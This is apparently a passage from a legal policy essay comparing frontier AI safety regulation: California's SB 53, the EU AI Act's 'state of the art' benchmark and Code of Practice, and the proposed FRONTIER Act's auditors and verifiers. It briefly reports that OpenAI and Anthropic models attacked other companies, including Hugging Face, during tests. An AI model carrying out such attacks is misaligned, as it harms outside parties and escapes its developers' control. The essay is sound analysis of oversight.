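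The same problem arose in July over "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework commits the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Several safety advocates thought the models that attacked Hugging Face had reached that level, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (2026). But the definition refers to finding unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, acknowledged that this left room for dispute, because the attack may not have involved the most serious flaws.

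A legislature could make developers bear the consequences of their own unclear drafting, for example by providing that a clarification published with a new model applies only to later models. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to meet the broader interpretation for GPT-5.3-Codex or delay its release. But holding developers more strictly to what they write gives them more reason to write less.

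### The incentive to promise less

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a company first decides how seriously to plan and then whether to carry out the plan, comparing the cost with the expected penalty at each stage. Suppose that keeping a promise to run a safety trial would delay a release and cost a developer $50 million. If the developer expects a one in two chance of a single $1 million penalty for skipping the trial, the expected penalty is $500,000. Unless breaking the promise would also do at least $49.5 million of damage to its reputation, the penalty is too small to give the developer a financial reason to run the trial.

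Raising the penalty to $200 million makes the expected cost of a breach $100 million, so the developer would now keep its promise. But it would have foreseen this when it wrote the plan, and could have promised only "appropriate testing", which would have let it skip the trial without breaking the law. Higher penalties therefore make companies follow strict plans but also discourage companies from writing them. Coglianese and Lazer expect that when a regulator cannot evaluate planning, companies will tend to write plans that minimize their own costs rather than maximize the benefit to society. Johnston similarly described SB 53's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

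Competition gives developers the same incentive even without a penalty. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had linked stronger safeguards to more capable models since 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

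The timing does not show that SB 53 caused the change, which came less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The title of the Semafor report suggests that competition was the reason. Anthropic had also announced in December 2025 that it would use a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and that its scaling policy would remain voluntary, so the law may never have required the company to keep its promise to pause. A developer with two such documents can put its most ambitious promises in the one it has no legal duty to follow, though SB 53's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to both.

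If the promise had been in the statutory framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the new text and a justification. The justification has some merit. A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to less careful rivals, and an honest statement that it will not pause alone is more useful to the public than a promise it would break under pressure. This is a reason to set a common minimum for all developers, but it does not show that self-written plans can supply one.

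OpenAI had already allowed itself a similar exception. When it revised its framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and announcing the adjustment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "a living document". Both companies' policies now allow a competitor's weaker safeguards to influence their own.

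### Publication and comparison

The main reply to these objections is that publishing a weak plan hurts the company. Massachusetts kept companies' pollution plans confidential, which, as Coglianese and Lazer point out, removed the pressure that local communities might have applied. Frontier AI frameworks are public, so journalists, rival developers, legislators and employees can compare them, and a company with a noticeably lax plan may lose customers, recruits or political goodwill.

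There is some evidence that outsiders check whether companies follow their published plans. The Midas Project made its complaint within days of the GPT-5.3-Codex release, by comparing the system card with the framework. In July, outside experts applied OpenAI's published definition of Critical to the Hugging Face attack and asked the company whether it had crossed its own threshold. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a different model, Astra, might meet that threshold. OpenAI might have disclosed this without public pressure, but readers could understand the disclosure and ask what the company would do next only because it had published the threshold.

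Comparing whole frameworks is harder. Each developer defines its own danger levels, so OpenAI's "High" has no fixed equivalent in another company's plan, and SB 53 does not require a common scale. Redactions may hide the most important details, such as how a developer protects its model weights. Customers also have limited reason to act on what they find. A business choosing a coding assistant cares whether the code works, and most of the people a pandemic would kill have no part in that purchase.

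Publication can also lower standards. A developer that reads its rivals' frameworks learns which of its own promises they have not matched, and therefore which ones put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic's revised policy, which makes a pause depend on the company's lead over competitors, shows how such comparisons can affect what a company will promise.

Comparing frameworks is most useful when someone can act on the result. If an agency found that one framework's pathogen threshold was far higher than those in other frameworks, it could ask the developer to justify it, as Canadian officials can with a fish processor before it starts work. California's attorney general can use the same comparison to support a claim that a developer misled the public, but he cannot bring a claim under section 22757.12 on the ground that the threshold is too high.

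## "State of the art" as a legal benchmark in the EU AI Act

Unlike SB 53, the EU AI Act gives officials grounds to object that a developer's safety plan is too weak. They can compare the plan with the "state of the art", meaning the most advanced methods available at the time. A developer that followed its own plan perfectly could still be in breach if the plan relied on outdated tests.

EU laws often use the phrase "state of the art" but rarely define it. Schmitz, in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, finds it in rules on data protection, medical devices, machinery and the security of essential services, none of which gives a standard definition. The usual reason for using it, as Germany's cybersecurity authority (the BSI) explains, is that technology changes faster than legislation. In product liability law, the state of knowledge at release can excuse a manufacturer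 from liability, whereas the AI Act makes the state of the art a minimum that developers must meet.

### Three benchmarks in German safety law

The best-known account of what "state of the art" demands comes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In December 1972, authorities granted the first partial construction permit for a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The law allowed a license only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria, but the Constitutional Court upheld the statute. Its decision compared three benchmarks that a legislature can use to keep safety law up to date. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the danger that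 a model could help a novice make a pathogen.

| Benchmark | What a court or agency has to find out | Application to the pathogen example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognized technical rules | What most practitioners accept | A written virology exam is enough if most developers rely on one |
| State of the art | Which advanced methods work, even if few people use them yet | The developer needs a trial with real novices if researchers have shown that such trials work better |
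| Existing scientific knowledge | Which precautions scientists consider necessary | If scientists think no existing test is good enough, the developer has to wait for a better one |

Generally recognized rules are the easiest benchmark to apply because a judge only has to establish the majority opinion among practitioners, but the court saw that they lag behind new technology. The state of the art avoids this lag because a method can qualify before it is generally recognized or proven in wide use. However, the facts are harder to establish, and Schmitz observes that a court or agency may have to take sides in disputes among engineers. Existing scientific knowledge is the strictest benchmark because, according to Schmitz, it covers necessary precautions even if they are not technically feasible.

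A single method can pass through all three. Schmitz cites a German IT security association, which says a measure begins as research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes a generally accepted rule as its use spreads. Eventually it loses recognition, and people should no longer rely on it. Requiring a phone code as well as a password, for example, was once an advanced safeguard and is now routine.

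The court accepted the vagueness deliberately. It reasoned that fixing safety standards in rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety", and that the executive is better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting precautions. It also acknowledged that this leaves a "regulatory deficit" that agencies and courts have to make up. The reasoning also applies to frontier AI, with an important difference in when officials apply the standard. Nobody could build the Kalkar reactor without a license, so officials had to apply the open standard before the danger existed. Because the AI Act requires no license for a frontier model, officials may first apply its standard after the public has started using the model.

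### Article 55 and the Code's definition

According to a summary by CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and secure the models against digital and physical intrusion. The article mentions the state of the art only in the duty to evaluate, which calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The requirements that protocols be standardised and state of the art are in tension, because a protocol usually becomes standard some time after it was new.

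CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on how to carry out these duties. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission counted more than 1,600 written submissions. One of the Code's three chapters covers Article 55, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter.

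The chapter defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time, so the benchmark is separate from industry consensus. The chapter defines "appropriate", which it uses throughout, to include best practices, the state of the art, or something even more innovative.

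On its own, "appropriate" would let a developer stop at best practice. But the chapter's first recital (an introductory clause that guides interpretation) says that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. The commitments themselves drop the word "often" for some tasks. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, to bring out their full abilities during testing, and to model and estimate risks.

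The exception for less advanced methods is narrow. According to *Constitution and Laws*, a page from the German environment ministry (BMUV), the court in the Kalkar decision read the nuclear statute as allowing a license only if the operator could "practically" rule out danger to life and health. The Code's "conclusively ruled out" is stricter wording, even though it decides only whether a developer may use an older method, while the Kalkar test decided whether a plant could operate at all. A written exam might conclusively show that a small model has too little knowledge of biology to help anyone. It could hardly do so for a frontier model, given how often testers have found new abilities after a test had found nothing of concern.

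The Code's definition is also broader than its German counterpart in one respect. Under Germany's emissions statute, an advanced process qualifies only if it has shown its "practical suitability" for limiting pollution. The Code refers to the forefront of research and has no such condition, so a single promising paper could arguably count. This brings it somewhat closer to the stricter standard of scientific knowledge, but the Code does not oblige a developer to hold back a model merely because researchers have not yet invented an adequate test.

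### Goals and fixed practices in the ten commitments

The chapter contains ten commitments, and most of them combine an open goal with a few fixed practices.

| Commitment | Left to judgment | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Whether the framework is state-of-the-art | An assessment at least every 12 months; an unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days |
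| 2. Identifying risks | Which additional risks are systemic | Four risks that everyone must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| 3. Analyzing risks | Whether tests and estimates match the state of the art | Some open-ended testing; external evaluators, with exceptions |
| 4. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Where to set danger thresholds and how large a safety margin to leave | For the four listed risks, measurable thresholds, including at least one that the model has not reached |
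| 5. Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are appropriate and robust enough | None; the chapter lists only examples |
| 6. Security mitigations | Which attackers to plan for beyond a stated minimum | Listed measures, such as multi-factor authentication, or alternatives that achieve the same objective |
| 7. Model Reports | Whether the reasons for release are convincing | A report to the AI Office by release, with at least five random samples from each relevant test |
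| 8. Allocating responsibility | What counts as a healthy risk culture | None; a listed division of roles earns a presumption of compliance |
| 9. Serious incidents | How many staff and how much money to assign | A first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| 10. Documentation | Whether the public needs a summary | Detailed records of the model and its tests for at least 10 years |

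The fixed practices mostly concern subjects, dates and records, so the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) can check them quickly. Whether a model is safe enough depends mainly on the judgments in the middle column. The security measures are an exception because the chapter names specific techniques, though it lets developers substitute others, much as New Zealand's building code let designers depart from an official solution.

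The fourth commitment is still mainly a plan-based duty, because developers set their own thresholds. CSET notes that fixing them in advance at least stops a company from relaxing them when a release is due. Unlike California's law, the commitment requires signatories to justify how their thresholds keep risk acceptable, and the thresholds must be "appropriate". The AI Office could therefore argue that a developer breached the commitment by setting a pathogen threshold far above any rival's, even if the developer had followed it.

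Developers make that justification in the Model Report, which comes close to a safety case. The report must include a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which the argument would fail. But the AI Office doesn't have to accept the report before the model goes on sale. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

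### External evaluators

A signatory must test its model for each systemic risk and also have qualified outsiders test it. The outsiders need expertise in the risk, secure handling of information, and financial, operational and managerial independence from the developer. They should receive adequate computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks.

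Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Other evaluators may have had longer, and the Code's 20 days are only an example, so this does not prove that OpenAI, a signatory, broke the Code. But the 20-day figure gives the AI Office a reason to ask why Apollo had so little time, which a general duty to use "appropriate" testing would not.

A developer can skip external testing if its model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already judged acceptable. It can also skip testing if it searches early for testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This second exception could apply often, because few organizations are able to test whether a frontier model can help with weapons, and several developers may want the same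 ones at the same time.

The chapter also requires developers to keep giving outside evaluators free access after release, unless the model again counts as similarly safe. Evaluators may publish their findings, and a developer's disclosure procedure can delay publication by no more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. METR's agreement for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, required OpenAI's approval for publication.

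### Who decides, and on what evidence

The developer first judges which methods meet the benchmark. Signatories must keep a record of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative, and produce it if the AI Office asks. The AI Office then makes its own assessment, with advice from a panel of 60 independent scientists. A company that the Commission fines can appeal to the EU's courts, where judges would have to decide what the best methods were on a given date, a task the Kalkar court warned was difficult.

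Evidence of the state of the art is fairly easy to find for ordinary technology. The BSI suggests looking at national and international standards, and at examples that have succeeded in practice. These sources offer little for frontier AI, because few standards cover dangerous-capability tests and there is no real-world record to check the tests against. The main alternatives are published research and the methods of other developers.

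A developer may not be able to see those methods, though. It must send the AI Office its framework and Model Reports almost entirely unredacted, but it need only publish summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Officials can therefore compare every signatory's tests, while each signatory knows only its own in full. A company could fall behind the forefront and not know until the AI Office told it. The Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs, could reduce the problem if members described their methods candidly to rivals.

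The arrangement also relies on a small staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit when enforcement was about to begin. A year earlier, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and recruit as aggressively as the UK's AI Security Institute. They also warned that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. A regulator that cannot follow those developments will tend to learn what the state of the art is from the companies it supervises.

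### Signing, refusing and harmonized standards

Companies subject to Article 55 must comply with it even if they choose not to sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can demonstrate compliance by adhering to the Code, with a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes offer. The Commission says it will focus enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code.

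Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) cautions that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Under Article 55, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonized standard, while companies may only "rely on" a code until such a standard appears. CSET therefore goes further than the statute when it claims that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity". Chambers' *Introduction* reports that signatories also received a one-year grace period from fines. This made little difference, because the Commission could not fine any of these developers until August 2, 2026.

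A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) predicts closer scrutiny of such companies. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The Code is therefore likely to be the benchmark even for companies that don't sign it.

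By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying at the time that other parts of the Act and Code would harm innovation and calling the copyright rules overreach. No leading Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is on the Commission's list of signatories.

Meta is the best-known company to refuse the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The scope complaint has some basis. Article 55 applies the state of the art to model evaluation, while the Code extends it to risk modeling, risk estimation and the safety framework itself. The Code also covers outside evaluators, which the article's four duties do not mention. But a voluntary code cannot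 add to the law, and Meta could argue for a narrower reading of Article 55 in its own submission. The uncertainty complaint is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code must satisfy the same vague article with less guidance.

The Act treats the Code as an interim measure until harmonized standards are available. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, with companies heavily represented on the committees, and a developer that follows one gets the presumption of conformity. This would make compliance much more predictable, but it could also lower the benchmark. Standards committees work by consensus and take years, and Schmitz notes that German law presumes technical standards to reflect the generally accepted rules, a grade below the state of the art. The presumption might therefore let developers comply by doing what most of them already did. Schmitz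 raises a similar concern about industry associations that draft their own security standards, because they have an interest in getting their own idea of best practice approved.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but newer models get no such delay (SCL, 2025, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

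The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives August 29. One set concerned safety and security, including external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other concerned copyright and training data. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, received the safety questions, and that some Chinese companies had also received requests.

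Virkkunen also said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how companies should carry out external evaluations. She said the models had become so advanced that assessing them was increasingly hard and required great expertise and enough time. By sending this guidance, the Commission itself began to define the state of the art. Officials can update a letter much faster than a statute or a harmonized standard. But unless they publish it, companies that did not receive it, outside evaluators and the public cannot tell what the benchmark now requires or challenge a poor choice.

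The Commission sharpened its public statements after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked other companies during tests. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Virkkunen said companies should not put a system on the market if they consider it very dangerous (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

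The formal steps have been more cautious. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request for information does not imply a breach. The Commission does not appear to have announced since whether any developer's tests meet the state of the art. Until the Commission or a court decides, developers have the Code's definition but no example of a method that failed to meet it.

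### When every developer's practice is poor

A benchmark that depends on other people's methods may be of little use if those methods are all bad. This was a realistic worry when the Code appeared. CSET cites reviews that found weak risk management at most or all frontier companies, almost none of which had defined an acceptable level of risk. In one review, fewer than half the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological terrorism.

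Under a benchmark of generally recognized rules, developers could comply by following a poor practice that they all shared. If they all used a written virology exam, for example, using that exam would be enough. The Code avoids this result because its state of the art "goes beyond best practice". A university's published trial with real novices could set the standard even if no company had ever run one. Learned Hand similarly concluded in *The T.J. Hooper* that a trade's habits do not settle what care requires.

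The benchmark helps much less if the research is also poor. Suppose the written exam would expose three of ten dangerous models and the best published trial would expose six. Moving every developer to the trial would catch three more, but four dangerous models would still reach the public even though their developers had used state-of-the-art tests. Under the stricter standard of scientific knowledge, an agency could refuse all ten, and every harmless model that the tests could not clear, until someone invented a better test.

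The Code partly addresses weak testing by requiring a safety margin that allows for the possibility that tests have missed some of a model's abilities. A developer with weak tests should therefore leave more room below its danger threshold or install safeguards earlier. It is also unsettled how much room is enough, and the developer decides first. The AI Office can object, but it would have to show that the margin was inappropriate without having a better test of its own.

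Companies can also influence how fast the forefront moves. The chapter's drafters assumed that only five to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations, and those providers control access to the models that researchers need for developing better tests. If none of them funds such work, the benchmark stays where it is and they all save money. In a similar case involving pollution controls, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology. The best protection against this is research outside the companies, along with the access to released models that independent evaluators have under the Code.

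### When one developer invents a costly better method

If one developer spent $40 million and four months on a supervised laboratory trial that revealed dangers every other test missed, its rivals would want to know whether they had to run one too.

On a literal reading of the Code, developers might have to follow the trial, because it is the new forefront. The German approach would allow more time. According to Schmitz, a measure usually becomes state of the art when it is mature enough to reach the market, and safety tests for frontier models have hardly any market. A sensible regulator would wait until another team had repeated the result, then give developers notice before expecting them to follow.

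Schmitz describes the state of the art as an objective test that takes no account of what a particular company can afford. EU laws usually soften this test with a separate clause. Data protection law lists the cost of implementation among the factors to consider. EU emissions law uses a related benchmark, "best available techniques", limited to those an industry can adopt under "economically and technically viable conditions". The Code's definition has no such economic limit. Its proportionality clause compares measures with the size of the risk, and it offers relief mainly to small and medium-sized companies.

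Leaving out cost could change whether the trial is required. Suppose the trial would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, averting $100 million in expected harm. If the four-month delay cost a rival $300 million in sales, Hand's test of reasonable care would not require the trial, because the burden exceeds the benefit, but a strict reading of the state of the art would. The AI Office could avoid that outcome by reading cost into the word "appropriate", though the chapter's definition of the word doesn't mention money. For pandemics costing trillions, both standards would require the trial.

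Other developers may also be unable to obtain the method. Schmitz suggests that a tool may not count as available if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. The inventor could instead keep its method secret. It would have to describe its evaluations to the AI Office in the Model Report, but the office must protect commercial secrets, so officials could know of a better test and be unable to tell other developers how to run it.

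A moving benchmark has mixed effects on innovation. Schmitz cites an argument that it encourages companies to innovate because they have to keep adapting. This is persuasive for companies that are behind. The leader has less reason to welcome such a benchmark, because once it has adopted the trial, it would find it hard to return to a cheaper test without falling below the forefront it created. It may still welcome a rule that imposes the same $40 million cost on its rivals. Under the Code, efficient alternatives with equal or better results merit "consideration for wider adoption" but are not compulsory, which leaves the AI Office some discretion.

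### "Industry-consensus best practices" in US law

The American phrase closest to "state of the art" is SB 53's "industry-consensus best practices". Its nearest equivalent in German law is the generally recognized rules, since both depend on agreement among practitioners. The SB 53 standard is weaker because developers only have to describe their approach to the practices, not follow them. The consensus is also that of the industry, which largely means the companies the law regulates, whereas the German court looked to practicing technicians in general.

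This wording affects the outcome of both hard cases. If every developer relied on a written exam, a California developer could comply by honestly describing the exam as the consensus practice. If one company then invented the $40 million trial, its rivals could ignore it, because one company's method is not a consensus and they would have no legal duty to help create one by adopting the trial. The results would be the same under New York's amended law.

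EU commitments could still affect American enforcement. If a large developer used one framework for both jurisdictions and promised state-of-the-art evaluations in it, SB 53 would make that promise enforceable in California. The attorney general could argue that the developer's tests had fallen behind the state of the art, even though SB 53 itself sets no such standard. The developer could avoid this by keeping a separate framework for California, as Anthropic said it would.

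## Developers' information advantage and outside verification

An attorney general who claims that a developer's tests have fallen behind the state of the art first has to find out what those tests were, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Both sides of the debate over frontier AI law appeal to this fact. Some conclude that developers know their models best and should therefore choose how to make them safe. Others conclude that a company with so much private knowledge can hide a dangerous model, so the law should prescribe safety practices and require outside checks.

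### Why developers might choose better safeguards

Suppose the developers of models A and B each have $10 million to spend on preventing misuse. A filter would stop 60 percent of model A's dangerous answers but only 20 percent of model B's, because model B already refuses most of the requests the filter would catch. Retraining would stop 20 percent of model A's dangerous answers and 60 percent of model B's. Each developer knows its own figures, but the regulator does not. Under a law that requires both to install a filter, the safeguards would stop an average of 40 percent. Under a law that lets each developer choose, they would stop 60 percent, provided each picks the safeguard that works best for its model.

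That proviso may not hold. If retraining also made model B worse at ordinary chemistry questions and cost its developer $30 million in sales, the developer would have a reason to choose the filter, and the flexible law would do no better than the rigid one. The argument for discretion therefore needs a second premise, that a developer loses more by releasing a dangerous model than it saves by neglecting safeguards. Penalties, lawsuits, a damaged reputation or the convictions of its staff might make that true, but most of these work only if somebody finds out that the model is dangerous.

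A developer may hold all the evidence about its model and still not understand it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. She said of the models, "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." A lack of understanding would weaken the case for deferring to the developer's judgment, but not the case for making it share the evidence.

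### Choosing the flattering test

Suppose there are five credible tests of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and each would detect a dangerous model 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. A regulator that picks one test will miss the danger 40 percent of the time. A developer that runs all five in private and publishes only a favorable result will have one to publish 92 percent of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If the law required it to publish all five, the chance that every result would be favorable is about 1 percent (0.4⁵). Real tests share blind spots, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but the developer could still mislead the public without falsifying anything.

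Drug companies used to have similar freedom to leave failed trials unpublished. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial that the researchers did not register before enrolling patients. A frontier AI law could likewise make developers register each safety evaluation before running it and report the result. The developer would still choose its tests, but it could no longer withhold bad results.

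Economic theory suggests that a regulator can sometimes get the information without such a rule. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller with verifiable information may reveal nearly all of it, because buyers who hear nothing assume the worst. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this can fail when the audience cannot tell whether the seller has the information, since silence may mean only that the seller has nothing to disclose. A developer that publishes no novice trial can likewise say that it never ran one. Registration would expose a trial that the developer ran and hid, but only a duty to test would address a developer that avoided running a trial so as not to learn the result.

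### Proving a breach of an outcome duty

The information gap causes more trouble for an outcome duty than for a prescribed practice. To prove a breach of the illustrative clause on pathogens, an agency would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, computing power, biologists, and the software tools an attacker might connect. The developer controls access to that version and can dispute how the agency used everything else. Until a disaster happens, the developer may be the only one that knows of the breach.

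This argument also assumes that the developer would keep quiet and that nobody else would speak. A company that expected its engineers to go to the press would gain less from silence, and leaders who feared a pandemic might call the agency themselves. If a law protected employees who reported dangers and gave outsiders access to the model, an outcome duty would be much easier to enforce. The developer's information advantage therefore doesn't settle the choice between outcome duties and prescribed practices, but it does give legislators a reason to place outsiders inside the company.

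### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act would have one outsider check whether a developer follows its plan and another judge whether the plan is good enough. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and AI-related spending over the preceding three years, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties | Outside check |
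|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | A public report on each new model; notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | A published framework; yearly registration | An annual audit of compliance with the framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Response to the verifier's findings | An IVO's judgment, at least every six months, of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

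King, who supports the bill, points out that a company must pass both financial tests to enter a tier, so a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and still not enter the highest tier. Under the bill's thresholds, such a company would not count as large if its revenue stayed below $50 million. It would have to report on its models and incidents, but no outsider would check the reports. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework avoids this gap. According to Baker Botts, it covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, so passing one of the two tests is enough.

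King compares the annual audit to a professor's quick check that an essay is complete and answers the question. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor has access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer may require the auditor to work on the premises and may restrict its notes and copies.

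The IVO has the harder job of judging the essay's argument. It sends each report to the developer and to the Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavorable one. The report must identify weaknesses and recommend corrections. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or intends to do about them, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary with a redacted copy. If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report again within seven days.

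A developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misses these steps risks a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Having safeguards that the IVO considers inadequate is not a listed violation, so a very large developer could apparently receive a damning report, reply on time that it disagreed, publish the summary and owe no penalty. The Under Secretary could close this gap in the rules she or he would have to write on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Until then, the IVO's judgment would have effect mainly through publicity, and through the emergency power if the danger were imminent.

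The bill puts more pressure on the IVO itself. The Under Secretary must revoke its license if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. The Under Secretary must also revoke the license if technology makes the IVO's methods obsolete. These rules give an IVO a reason to document the problems it finds. But the bill also protects a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception only for victims who prove willful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that made a mistake would therefore mainly risk losing its license, and only if the Under Secretary noticed.

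### How a useful model could pass at a high risk

The IVO has to judge whether safeguards are adequate to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The examples below are invented and cover one year of use. They put the cost of a pandemic that kills a million people at $10 trillion.

| | General assistant | Specialist research model |
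|---|---|---|
| Anticipated benefits | $300 billion | $50 million |
| Chance of contributing to the pandemic | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected harm | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The assistant passes although it is 1,000 times more dangerous. A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to almost 10 percent over a decade, and it is ten times the 0.1 percent limit that Clymer and colleagues suggested as an example for safety cases. The IVO would also judge each model separately, so if five companies each released an assistant like this one, all five could pass, and the chance of a pandemic in a single year would be about 5 percent.

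The test also differs from Learned Hand's. He asked whether one more precaution would prevent more harm than it cost. Suppose a $500 million safeguard would halve the assistant's risk and avert $50 billion of expected harm. Under Hand's test, a reasonable developer would install it. But the assistant's benefits already outweigh its risk, so under the bill's definition an IVO could find its mitigation acceptable without the safeguard. The Under Secretary's regulations might still include the safeguard as a minimum requirement.

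The result depends on what the IVO compares the model with. If customers could get $250 billion of the same benefits from a safer rival, releasing the assistant would add only $50 billion, less than its expected harm, so it would fail. The definition refers to a model's own anticipated benefits and does not specify a comparison. A developer would prefer to count all the benefits its customers get from the model.

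Developers' private knowledge makes this worse, because they can measure benefits far better than risks. They can estimate a product's value to customers from sales and usage logs, but estimates of the chance of a pandemic depend on disputed tests and guesses about attackers. If experts put the assistant's risk anywhere between one in 1,000 and one in 10, its expected harm would lie between $10 billion and $1 trillion. The IVO could then justify either a pass or a failure by choosing which expert to rely on.

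Still, the test has a serious defense. Drug regulators approve dangerous cancer treatments because the benefits to patients outweigh the harms, and a fixed limit on risk can lead to more deaths. Suppose the assistant sped up medical research enough to save 50,000 people a year. Its 1 percent chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, so banning it would lead to 40,000 more deaths a year on average. But a cancer patient chooses the drug and gets the benefit, whereas the people a pandemic kills may never have used the model. A catastrophe could also damage hospitals, governments and trade, and a count of expected deaths leaves out that damage. A legislature that accepts this reasoning could keep the benefits test and add a maximum risk and a duty to take cheap precautions.

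### Emergency orders

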